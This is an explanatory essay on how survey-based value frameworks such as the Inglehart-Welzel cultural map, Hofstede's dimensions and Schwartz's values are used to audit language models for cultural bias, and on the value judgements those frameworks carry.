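# Hidden value judgements in the descriptive value frameworks used to audit AI systems

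## How AI systems are scored on frameworks of human values

A value framework is a fixed list or set of dimensions that researchers use to sort and score people's values. Social scientists built the well-known ones to compare nations or individuals. They collect the scores with questionnaires, asking people how important God is in their lives, whether most people can be trusted, and whether being rich matters to them. Since the early 2020s, computer scientists have asked similar questions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and scored the answers much as they would score a person's. They often call this an audit, or a test of "cultural alignment".

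People all over the world use a fairly small number of models to write, look things up and ask for advice. Auditors worry that if those models answer contested questions the way people in one region would, they may shift everyone else's writing and opinions toward that region's views, and no user could tell from a single conversation. A questionnaire that people have answered for decades looks like a good way to check for this, because auditors can compare the model's answers with theirs.

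### The four frameworks

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel made their cultural map to show how values differ between societies and change as societies modernise. Their data come from the World Values Survey, whose researchers have interviewed people in more than 90 countries since 1981. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ten survey indicators yield two scores for each respondent, and that the average scores for a country's respondents are its coordinates on the map. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which combine tolerance, trust, political participation and personal autonomy.

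Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, worked at IBM in the late 1960s and early 1970s and built his dimensions from the answers of people in its offices around the world. According to the textbook chapter *Cultural Characteristics*, the data covered over 100,000 people in more than 30 countries. He wanted to explain why people in different countries expect different things from a workplace, and managers still use the results for that. Hofstede's own summary, *Dimensionalizing Cultures* (2011), lists six dimensions: power distance (roughly, how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Each country gets a single score on each dimension, usually between 0 and 100.

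Moral foundations theory is a psychological theory that Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues developed from 2004 onwards to explain why moral judgements differ between cultures and political camps. In its classic form it has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for testing models on several value systems, describes them as innate modules. Someone who fills in the theory's questionnaire gets an average score for each foundation, and together these scores give a short profile of that person's moral concerns.

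The psychologist Shalom Schwartz looked for values that people everywhere would recognise, and in 1992 he published tests of his theory in 20 countries. The theory has ten basic values, including self-direction, which covers freedom and independence, and benevolence, which covers care for the welfare of others. Schwartz arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A person's score is ten numbers that show how they rank the values.

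Hofstede's dimensions and the cultural map place countries, while the other two frameworks profile individuals. Anyone who audits a language model has to decide whether it will stand in for a country or an individual, since it is neither. The practice continues nonetheless, and *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026) uses a model to check survey questions against the dimensions of Schwartz, Hofstede and Inglehart, along with those of GLOBE, a later cross-national study of leadership.

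### Description, baseline and target

Researchers use these frameworks in three ways, and they often slide from one to another within a single paper.

The most modest use of a framework is to describe a system's answers in the framework's terms. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), for example, collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models and compared the models on Schwartz's ten values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scored models on the same values less directly. It gave them 242 survey items, marked each item as counting for or against one or more of the values, and added or subtracted the answers accordingly. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many such studies and found that models including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and the Llama family tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security in their answers, and to score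 low on power and achievement.

An audit baseline adds a reference point, such as a national average, and the researcher reports how far the system is from it. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a study that compared models' moral judgements with those of 90,802 people in 48 countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, which includes a 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, and compared the answers with human values in different countries. In each study, the researchers had to choose whose answers would count as zero distance.

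With an alignment target, developers try to make the system match a pattern of values. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, did this by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. They compared three models with World Values Survey answers for 63 demographic groups in three countries, then trained each model on the five groups it matched worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, the mismatch fell by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the cultural map instead, turning its survey questions into scenarios to place models on the map and steer them.

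The same number can serve as a description, a baseline or a target, so the three are easy to confuse, but each needs different support. A description only has to be accurate. Someone who sets a baseline must justify comparing the system with this population rather than another, and someone who sets a target must explain why the system ought to resemble it.

### One audit, step by step

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024) is probably the best-known audit that uses the cultural map. It covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), so its numbers are out of date, but its procedure is still in use.

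They started with 393,536 human responses from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The responses came from 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. They excluded five countries that had no valid answers to at least one of the map's ten questions, which left 107.

Eight of the ten questions are about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are small indices of whether a respondent puts goals such as free speech ahead of order and stable prices, and whether they would rather children learn independence or obedience and religious faith.

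Each model received these questions with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and had to reply with only a score or an option. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answers, the team used ten versions of the instruction, with phrases such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. The team tested GPT-3 with only one version because OpenAI retired it before they could try the rest.

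To place a model on the map, the team standardised its answers using the means and standard deviations of the human answers. They then applied the weights from a principal component analysis of the human data, a method that compresses many related answers into a few dimensions. This gives two numbers, PC1 and PC2, which they rescaled to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

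y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular)

The models' answers play no part in fixing the axes. The distance between a model and a country is the ordinary straight-line distance between their two points:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

All five models fell on the self-expression side of the map but were spread out along the other axis. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and farthest from Jordan (4.10) and Libya (4.00).

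The team then tried a remedy they call cultural prompting. They repeated the exercise for every country, this time telling the model that it was an average human being "born in" and "living in" that country, such as Thailand or Jordan. On average, this brought the model's answers closer to the real ones.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries where the distance shrank |
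|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The averages don't show how sharply the distances for some countries rose or fell. When GPT-4o was asked to portray people from each country, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its default closeness to Finland therefore did not mean that it could portray Finns on request.

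Tao and colleagues call the distance between a model's answers and a country's survey average "cultural bias". Taken literally, this sets a standard that no model can meet if it gives everyone the same answers. GPT-4o's distances imply that Finland and Jordan lie at least 3.9 units apart on the map, so any single default position must be far from at least one of them. Cultural prompting avoids this problem by having the model answer differently for each country. Tao and colleagues encourage developers to monitor their models with this method and to test whether cultural prompting brings them closer to each country. This turns the survey average from a baseline into a target. They acknowledge that they prompted only in English and that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use.

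Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the procedure on twelve later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten fell in the self-expression half, although their exact positions could move a long way with the tone of the prompt.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) examined more closely how naming a country affects a model's answers. They gave four models, including GPT-5.4, 101 questions from the World Values Survey and measured the gap between each model's answers and those of real respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's initial gap was about 0.34. Asking it to answer as a person from the country narrowed the gap by only 0.031, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer narrowed it by only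 0.073.

### How researchers justify the choice

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) is a rare overview of how researchers decide what to align a model with. Dönmez and Falenska searched the ACL Anthology, a large online archive of computational linguistics research, for entries from 2022 to early August 2025. Of 34,135 entries with English abstracts, 1,089 matched at least two keywords from a list that included "align", "value", "moral" and "prefer". Sorting these automatically by topic and removing unrelated clusters, such as medicine or code generation, left 790. Three master's students read the titles and abstracts and judged 497 to be about alignment, 291 of them about its social side. The review excludes ten of the 291 that went beyond text, leaving 281 papers.

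The students also labelled each paper's goal, such as safety, fairness or personalisation. The most common label was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 of the 281 papers, followed by safety with 62. Dönmez and Falenska closely read the 66 papers on value theories, moral psychology and cross-cultural comparison, where the four frameworks mostly appear. Some authors tied their measurements to an established theory, while others used "values" for whatever they could probe or optimise. Across the whole set, authors often did not make clear which behaviour they wanted, whose judgements counted and why, or how far the results would apply beyond the data.

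The figure of 69 may be somewhat too high, since the students worked from abstracts and a paper can state its aim after the abstract. The review's standard for justification is, if anything, lenient. Dönmez and Falenska counted a design choice as justified if its authors linked it to a named theory, a social-science construct or a reasoned argument. A team that scores a model on Schwartz's values because Schwartz's theory is well known would meet that standard. Even so, Dönmez and Falenska found that authors rarely justified their choices.

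When auditors give reasons for choosing a framework, they mostly cite its standing. Tao and colleagues call the cultural map "an established method". *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) describes Schwartz's theory as "cross-culturally validated", and *Do LLMs Have Values?* credits it with "robust cross-cultural theoretical foundations". These are reasons to trust the frameworks as measures of people, but they don't explain why Schwartz's ten values or the cultural map's two axes are the right things to know about a chatbot.

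In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) compared the World Values Survey with Hofstede's dimensions. They preferred the survey because Hofstede's data began with IBM employees and nobody has updated them through comparable waves of surveys. They studied the people who rate whether AI output is safe. Their search returned 1,062 candidate records, but they found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and their geographic background. Most of the eight gave no theory of culture for the make-up of their rater pools.

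### Who relies on the scores

The practice is mainly academic. No laboratory or regulator appears to base a decision, such as whether to release or approve a model, on a score from any of the four frameworks. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, a 2024 study, applied Schwartz's theory to models with mental health care in mind. It noted that there were no established principles for alignment and that each company followed its own approach.

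Laboratory staff do take part in the research. Two Google employees and a Google DeepMind intern wrote the study of safety raters. They found that a rater's cultural zone on the map helped predict safety ratings in six datasets, beyond what demographics such as age and gender could predict. They also estimated that roughly 10% of the items they examined would probably pass as safe if the raters came from too few cultures. These findings are a good argument for recruiting raters more widely, which a company could do immediately, but Google has not made wider recruitment a condition of release.

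Researchers in this field often say that their work is only descriptive. Wedgwood and colleagues call alignment "strong" when a prompt moves a model's answers well towards a country's, and add that they take no position on whether that is good. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generative AI, suggests reading the World Values Survey's cultural map "as a relational field rather than a ranking". But the association that runs the survey says, in presenting the 2023 edition of the map, that as populations grow richer and better educated, their descendants move towards the secular and self-expressive corner, and it calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression". This raises the question of what else auditors endorse when they use the map to report a model's position.

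## How a description can contain a value judgement

A normative commitment is a judgement about what is good, right or better that a method depends on, whether or not anyone states it. The association behind the World Values Survey stated one openly when it called movement across its map a moral progression. Most are harder to find because they lie in the choice of questions or in the decision about whose answers to average. An auditor who borrows a questionnaire inherits these commitments.

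The real frameworks come with decades of data and plenty of defenders, so it is easier to start with an invented one. Suppose some researchers write a Family Maturity Scale and ask adults in two countries, Northland and Southland, whether they agree with four statements:

- Grown children should choose their own work, even if their parents object.
- Grown children should choose whom they marry, even if their parents object.
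- Grown children should leave home as soon as they can afford to.
- Grown children should keep what they earn for themselves.

Each agreement earns a point. The researchers call people near 4 "mature" and people near 0 "dependent". They interview one adult per household and average the scores by country, which gives Northland 3.2 and Southland 1.4. Their explanation is that people lean on their families while they are poor and grow out of it once wages and pensions make them secure. An auditor then puts the same statements to a chatbot. The chatbot agrees with three, which puts it 0.2 points from Northland and 1.6 from Southland, so the auditor reports a bias towards Northland.

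### Where the judgements enter

All of those numbers could be accurate and the scale would still contain judgements in four places: selection, direction, unit and explanation.

Selection is the decision about what to count as a value. The four statements are about what grown children may do for themselves, not what they owe others. Suppose the researchers had instead asked about four duties, such as paying for a parent's care, and that Southland averaged 3.6, Northland averaged 2.2, and the chatbot agreed with all four. The chatbot would then be 0.4 from Southland and 1.8 from Northland, and the auditor would report the opposite bias. Dupré (2025), in *Disorder*, argues that living things, including people, can be classified in many ways, and that the classifications are typically value-laden.

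A scale's direction is which end reads as better. Few people would want their country to become less mature, so the names used here make the more mature end read as better.

The unit is the group whose answers the researchers pool. Southland's average of 1.4 could mean that 35% of its respondents agree with every statement and 65% with none, in which case no respondent holds a view close to the average. Interviewing one adult per household also matters if that adult is usually a parent, because grown children in the same household might answer differently about who should choose their spouses.

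A theory of why people hold their values can also contain a value judgement. The researchers explain low scores by what low scorers lack. They offer no similar explanation for high scores, as if people would agree with the four statements unless something prevented them.

None of this is a mistake in the ordinary sense. If a clerk typed 1.4 instead of 2.4, someone can check the forms. If the interviewers only reached the cities, the sample is biased, and everyone can agree on the remedy because everyone already agrees that villagers count. Letting one adult speak for a household is a different kind of decision, and no amount of further interviewing will show whether it was right. (The explanation is a partial exception, because it includes a factual claim that could turn out false.)

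The researchers' motives are a separate matter. They may have wanted to protect young people from forced marriages, or just to publish something. A Southland patriarch could use the same questionnaire for his own purposes, and its four statements would still be about freedom. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova points out that scientists can hold a commitment implicitly, by following a procedure that the founders of their research programme chose long before. People who audit chatbots are usually in that position. Alexandrova distinguishes such commitments from six other ways values enter science, including the choice of topic, ethical limits on experiments, decisions about how much evidence is enough, and fraud.

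A value commitment is not automatically a bias. Anderson (2004) proposes in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that value judgements guide research illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. The Family Maturity team has a fair defence by that test, because Southland could have scored higher than Northland.

### Taylor's value slope

The best-known argument that a framework can unintentionally favour some values is in the philosopher Charles Taylor's *Neutrality in Political Science* (1967). Many political scientists of the time held that their findings left everyone as free as before to choose their values. Taylor accepts this for narrow findings. For example, the fact that French workers tend to vote Communist may please or dismay someone, but it does not support either reaction.

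Explaining the vote is harder because any political event has indefinitely many features, most of them irrelevant. Researchers therefore need a framework, by which Taylor means an account of which features matter and what can cause what. Adopting a framework also means accepting that societies can differ in some ways and not in others. An orthodox Marxist, for example, thinks that capitalist societies do not really differ in who wields power, whichever party is in office, and that the differences that matter are in class structure.

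Taylor argues that a theory of political behaviour has to include some idea of people's needs, wants and purposes, because these affect what people do. The dimensions of a framework will therefore usually sort societies by how well they meet people's needs, among other things. Taylor also holds that if something meets a human need, want or purpose, this is always a reason to call it good, although other reasons may outweigh it. Anyone who accepts the dimensions then has a reason to prefer one end. Taylor compares a framework to a map of the possibilities and writes that it has "its own built-in value slope".

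Taylor's main example is *Political Man* (1959), in which the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the conditions for stable democracy. Lipset thought that rich and poor always have conflicting interests. In some societies the conflict is so bitter that only despotism holds the country together. Others are peaceful, but only because the poor have no organisation and a minority runs the country for its own benefit. Taylor pictures the range as an L, with these two kinds of society at the ends and democracies at the angle, where people fight out their differences openly and without violence. If these are the choices, Taylor argues, it is hard to choose anything but democracy. Lipset called the goodness of democracy a premise of his book. Taylor thinks "upshot" would have been the better word, since readers who accept Lipset's analysis of class have little alternative but to conclude that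 democracy is good.

Taylor distinguishes two ways someone could still object to the slope. One is to override the valuation with another consideration. Harry Lime, the racketeer in the film *The Third Man*, thinks that violent societies produce great art. A person who prefers violence for that reason can admit that peace is better in every other respect and leave Lipset's framework unchanged. The other way is to undermine the valuation by denying that the thing has the property people valued it for. Suppose someone argues that peaceful societies stagnate and then collapse or fall to invaders. If so, peace doesn't spare people violence, which was the reason for preferring it. The range of possible societies is also different from the one Lipset described, so he would have to redraw his L. Lipset himself undermines the ideal of a society without factions, which Rousseau's followers admire,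 by arguing that such harmony always means some group has been shut out.

Taylor concludes that nobody can undermine the values without altering the framework. Suppose a critic says that people are happier under unquestioned norms and that democracy makes them miserable. Miserable citizens would look for certainty elsewhere, which would make democracies less stable than Lipset thought, so the critic has changed the political theory along with the values.

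This part of the argument seems weaker than the rest. A devout Southlander could accept everything the Family Maturity team says about why people want independence from their parents, and predict the same behaviour, but still regard that want as a form of pride. Taylor would have to count this as overriding, meaning that satisfying the want is good to some extent but something else matters more. The Southlander would say that satisfying it isn't good at all. They disagree about whether satisfying a want is always good to some extent. Taylor defends this as part of what the word "good" means, but people in many religious and ascetic traditions would not accept it.

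He concludes only that a framework "tends to support" certain values, and that people who reject those values have to argue for their position. He doesn't consider this slope towards some values a fault. For example, if Lipset was right about class, his readers should think better of democracy.

Taylor is writing about frameworks that explain, and the average scores of two countries on four statements are much closer to the French workers' vote than to such a framework. If the Family Maturity Scale has a slope, the slope must come from the names or from the theory that accompanies the numbers.

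### Thick concepts and mixed claims

Some words describe and evaluate at once. When we call someone courageous, we report how they behave in danger and also praise them. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a term from Bernard Williams, and contrast them with thin ones such as "good" and "right", which barely describe the things they evaluate. "Mature", "cruelty", "poverty" and "well-being" are all thick.

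Scientists routinely make claims that use thick concepts, and Alexandrova proposes calling these "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. The judgement may be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person).

One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test it, psychologists must first decide what well-being is. The three main candidates are a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing, or functioning well. Each choice rules out some findings. Researchers who measure satisfaction can never find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and those who measure feelings can never find that a tortured artist is, however warmly the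 artist endorses the life. Likewise, the Family Maturity team cannot find that someone who wants their parents to choose their spouse is fully mature. Some of the team's conclusions were predetermined after all, even though its ranking of the two countries was not.

A claim can be mixed without containing any evaluative language. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, gives the example of how English officials counted deaths from COVID-19. At first they included every death after a positive test, however long after. Later they included only deaths within 28 days of one. Both definitions are purely factual, but the officials' original choice reflected a value judgement, because they wanted to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic. Similarly, checking whether someone's body mass index is above 30, the threshold for obesity, takes only arithmetic,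 but doctors drew the line there to pick out people at high risk of a condition they consider undesirable.

Similarly, a value auditor can write a whole paper in descriptive sentences such as "The chatbot is 1.6 points from Southland" while relying throughout on a judgement about which four statements matter.

Alexandrova sees two dangers in this, imposition and inattention. Researchers impose a value when they build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. They are inattentive when they do not notice that they have made a value judgement. She quotes an economist at the British Treasury who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She proposes rules for handling mixed claims rather than a ban on them.

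### The case for neutrality

Max Weber, the German sociologist most closely associated with value-free social science, did not think researchers could work without values. Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, defends Weber's position, which he thinks critics have mostly caricatured. Value relevance means that researchers have to use practical values to choose what to study, partly because social life is not already divided into natural kinds, and partly because people want knowledge they can act on. Value neutrality means that, once they have chosen, researchers aim only to establish the facts. They should care about truth and may also care about politics, but they should try to keep their politics from distorting the answer, and they should not present a value conclusion as if their research had validated it.

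Hammersley's example is poverty. People with opposed politics care how much poverty there is and why it rises or falls, so a study of it need not take a side. But the definition of poverty depends partly on values, so a neutral researcher tries several definitions and reports what difference they make, instead of promoting one as the only valid one. Researchers may even draw value conclusions, provided these are conditional, such as "if you hold these values, then on the available facts you should probably recommend this." The Family Maturity team could follow this advice by publishing scores for freedom and for duty side by side.

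That is a good answer to anyone who thinks selection alone makes a study partisan. But it has a weakness. Hammersley admits in a note that Weber said little about how researchers should choose among the possible value-relevance frameworks, and that the choice is hard to settle in practice. He adds that some researchers have worked within the frameworks that suit governments or companies and neglected others. The lack of guidance is a serious problem for value audits, because an auditor often uses a single framework and chooses it for its reputation.

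The philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), defends neutrality by distinguishing two senses of "value judgement". A physiologist who decides that an animal is anaemic makes what Nagel calls a characterising judgement, by comparing the animal with a standard, roughly a normal number of red blood cells. Saying that anaemia is bad is an appraising judgement, and the physiologist can make the first judgement without accepting the second. Nagel thinks the same is true of a sociologist who calls a community's attitude to its gods "mercenary". The word usually carries disapproval, and he concedes that separating the description from the disapproval can be difficult and often isn't worth the trouble. But he regards these as practical difficulties that also arise in physics, where an engineer who calls a pump inefficient is expressing disapproval as well as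 describing it. He also argues that choosing a subject out of interest, as a physiologist who studies body temperature does too, has no bearing on whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

On Nagel's view, then, researchers can use "mature" to mean only "agrees with these four statements", and readers who take it as praise are adding a judgement that the researchers can deny making.

Alexandrova replies that this moves the value judgement without removing it. The natural way to carry out Nagel's proposal is to write conditionals, such as "if well-being is good functioning over a whole life, then happiness can impede it". Somebody still has to decide what goes after the "if". Scientists could use the definition of the community they are studying, but its members disagree, and any way of settling their disagreement is itself normative. They could use every definition in circulation, but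 there are too many once knowledge of God and meditative states are included, and shortening the list requires judging which are plausible. Or they could leave values to philosophers and the public, but Alexandrova objects that questions of value arise throughout a study and that scientists learn about them from the facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to think attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they knew how living in institutions affected orphans.

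Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, replies that Alexandrova conflates two questions. Holroyd argues that researchers should write conditionals wherever they can, even though doing so will not make science value-free. A study of social class and saving that begins "if class is what people say it is" will at least not mislead a later economist who defines class by occupation. Holroyd also considers an objection from the philosopher Uwe Peters, that scientists choose their definitions before the science begins, which would leave the science itself neutral. Holroyd thinks this draws the boundary of science in an odd place. Their disagreement hardly matters for an audit, because somebody chose the definition either way and readers need to know what it was.

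Stating findings as conditionals would help auditors a good deal. "If family values are attitudes to the freedom of grown children, this chatbot is closer to Northland" is clumsy, but a Southlander can immediately see the definition of family values they might dispute.

More recently, Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025) defend neutrality in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*. They accept that values shape the definition of a thick concept but deny that values need to play any part in testing claims about it. Their example is "hypersegregation", which the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989. Massey and Denton had analysed 20 indices of how minorities are distributed across American cities and found that the indices fell into five dimensions. They could not tell from the statistics whether all five counted as segregation. They included the concentration of a minority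 near the city centre partly because the centre had the oldest and worst housing. They called a minority hypersegregated if it scored at least 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, on four of the five dimensions.

The sociologists Rima Wilkes and John Iceland applied this definition to the 2000 census and found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none. Researchers who saw no harm in segregation would have got the same figures from the same data. Risjord and colleagues argue that if the researchers' values had changed the result, they could only have made it less reliable.

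They are right about the testing, and a Southlander who dislikes the Family Maturity Scale cannot dispute the 1.6 on political grounds. But they also say that someone with opposing politics may reject the inquiry as irrelevant and start another with different concepts, so the objection to selection remains unanswered. Hypersegregation also shows that factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to vary together, is not enough to establish which groups should be included in the concept.

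Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among philosophers who work on the subject that the ideal of value-free science is untenable, though new defences of it appear regularly. In one of these, *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'* (2024), Stamenkovic asks only that scientists minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject a claim. Auditors could fully meet that demand without examining the questionnaire they had borrowed.

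### Renaming the poles

If only the wording of a scale implies that one end is better than the other, changing the wording should remove that implication. For example, we could label the top of the Family Maturity Scale A and the bottom B, and drop "maturity" from the title.

The praise disappears when the ends of the scale are labelled with letters instead of by maturity. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a discussion on the Brains blog, describes a test that shows the difference. Linguists state something, explicitly cancel the part in doubt, and check whether the result sounds contradictory. "Southlanders are less mature, and there is nothing worse about that" sounds strained, while "Southlanders are nearer to B, and there is nothing worse about that" sounds fine. The researchers could even make the bottom of the scale sound better than the top by calling the top "detached"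 and the bottom "loyal".

Reversing a scale does not change the distances between scores. Subtracting every score from 4 gives Northland 0.8, Southland 2.6 and the chatbot 1.0, so the chatbot is still 0.2 from Northland and 1.6 from Southland. Likewise, if the publishers of the cultural map swapped left and right, GPT-4o would be as close to Finland as before. If an auditor reports only distances, the numbers therefore do not depend on the scale's direction, but readers who know which end the framework's creators admire may well read a direction into them.

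Renaming doesn't change the selection, which still omits the duties, or the unit, which still leaves out the grown children.

Whether the explanation is neutral is less clear. In it, B is still what people believe while they are poor and afraid, and A is what they come to believe once they are safe. Taylor met the same problem in *Power and Society*, by Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan. They defined a libertarian government by initiative, individuality and choice, and an authoritarian one by obedience, conformity and coercion, while insisting that they were only describing. Taylor thought the problem lay not in careless wording but in the alternative itself, between people who can judge for themselves and people whom others manipulate. It is hard to be indifferent between these conditions, whatever anyone calls them.

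The Family Maturity team's explanation is slightly less loaded than that. The fact that people give something up when they become secure does not show that it was bad. If people stopped knowing their neighbours once they could afford cars, nobody would conclude that knowing them had been a mistake. Concluding that B is worse because people outgrow it requires a further premise, either that people judge better when they are secure or that B was only ever a substitute for security. Nagel would say that this premise is the appraisal, and that researchers are free to leave it out. He is right about the logic, but Taylor is right that the Southlanders now have to explain why their values are more than a symptom of poverty, while nobody asks the Northlanders to explain theirs. Inglehart and Welzel's language of human development raises the same issue, and renaming the axes of their map would not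 settle it.

A different explanation would remove most of the slope, the suggestion that one end of the scale is better. Suppose families in Southland own their land jointly, so that one child's marriage or choice of work affects everybody's living, while Northlanders earn individual wages. Each set of answers then suits the circumstances of the people who give it, and neither looks like something they will outgrow. With this explanation, and with the ends named A and B, it is hard to see which end a reader is meant to prefer. Evidence could help decide between the two explanations. If Southlanders who grew richer but kept their joint land went on scoring near 0, that would count against the theory about security and the slope that rests on it.

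Direction is therefore the easiest commitment for researchers to avoid, because they only have to give up a flattering name. They can also publish the scores without the explanation, but they may then lose their reason for putting these four statements on one scale. It is usually better to keep the explanation, test it, and not treat a value as worse because people outgrow it.

Researchers have to choose which questions to ask and whose answers to average, but they can vary both choices and check whether the verdict on the chatbot changes. They can ask about duties as well as freedoms, interview the grown children, and report how much people within a country disagree. In this example the verdict changes, because the chatbot is close to Northland on freedom and close to Southland on duty. An auditor who reports only the freedom score has decided that freedom is what matters about families,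 and should explain that decision to the people of Southland.

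## The cultural map and its idea of progress

The invented Family Maturity Scale rests on the idea that people hold one set of values while they are poor and grow into another once they are secure. That is a crude version of the theory behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The real theory has far better evidence, and Inglehart and Welzel were more open than most researchers about which direction they considered an improvement. An auditor can use their map without sharing that opinion, but only up to a point, because the opinion has shaped some parts of the map more than others.

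### From ten questions to two axes

The World Values Survey's questionnaire for 2010–2014 had 258 questions, as De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020), in *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, point out. The map uses ten indicators. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, set out which answers count towards which pole:

| Indicator | Answer that moves a country up, towards secular-rational values |
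|---|---|
| Importance of God | Less important |
| Qualities children should learn | Independence and determination, not religious faith and obedience |
| Abortion | More justifiable |
| National pride | Less proud |
| Greater respect for authority in future | A bad thing |

| Indicator | Answer that moves a country right, towards self-expression values |
|---|---|
| Most important national goals | More say for the people and free speech, not order and stable prices |
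| Happiness | Happier |
| Homosexuality | More justifiable |
| Signing a petition | Has done it |
| Trust | Most people can be trusted |

For the question about national goals, respondents pick the two most important from a list of four. Someone who picks order and stable prices scores 1, someone who picks free speech and more say for the people scores 3, and a mixed pair scores 2. People who care equally about all four still have to leave two out.

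Average answers differ widely between countries. In the data that De Benedictis and colleagues used, about 67% of people in the Netherlands thought most people could be trusted, against about 3% in the Philippines. On the ten-point scale for whether homosexuality is justifiable, Sweden averaged 8.5 and Armenia 1.1.

Inglehart reduced these averages to two coordinates with factor analysis. De Benedictis and colleagues repeated the procedure for 54 countries. They averaged each country's answers to each question and ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 54 rows and ten columns. If z₁ to z₁₀ are a country's standardised averages, the first component is a weighted sum of them:

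PC1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

The method finds the weights that spread the countries out as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Here the two sums captured 71% of the variation between countries. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that the same two dimensions appeared in surveys from 1990, 1995–1998 and 2000–2001, although the set of countries changed.

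The two axes reflect a real pattern in the data. Countries where more people sign petitions also tend to have more people who accept homosexuality. But the analysis can only group the questions that someone chose to include, and it doesn't fully determine where the axes go. Rotating them doesn't change the distance between any two countries. In the replication by De Benedictis and colleagues, the importance of God and the acceptance of abortion fell mainly on the first component, together with trust and petitions, although the standard scoring puts the first two on the other axis. A rotation like that wouldn't change the distances an auditor measures, but a sentence such as "the model is secular but not self-expressive" might no longer be true.

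The averages also leave out how values combine within a country. De Benedictis and colleagues imagine two countries where half the people believe in God and half trust others, but only in one country are the believers the people who trust others. The map would put both countries at the same point. When the team measured such combinations, the differences between countries were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with distances on the map.

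### Why security should change what people want

Lundgren (2015), in *Knowledge production and the World Values Survey*, traces the theory to surveys that Inglehart ran in the United States and Western Europe in the 1970s. The older generations, whom Inglehart called materialists, more often chose goals such as fighting crime, holding down prices and keeping a strong defence. People born after the Second World War, whom he called postmaterialists, more often chose free speech, more say at work, more beautiful cities and a society where ideas count for more than money.

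He explained the difference with the scarcity hypothesis, which holds that people give priority to whatever is in short supply. He also drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy of human needs puts food and safety before esteem, knowledge and beauty. Inglehart observed that a third car adds little for a family that already has two, so people who grow up prosperous turn to other things. He also claimed, and this matters a great deal for the later disputes, that people form their basic values before adulthood and rarely change them afterwards. A country's values should therefore follow its prosperity with a delay, as younger generations replace older ones.

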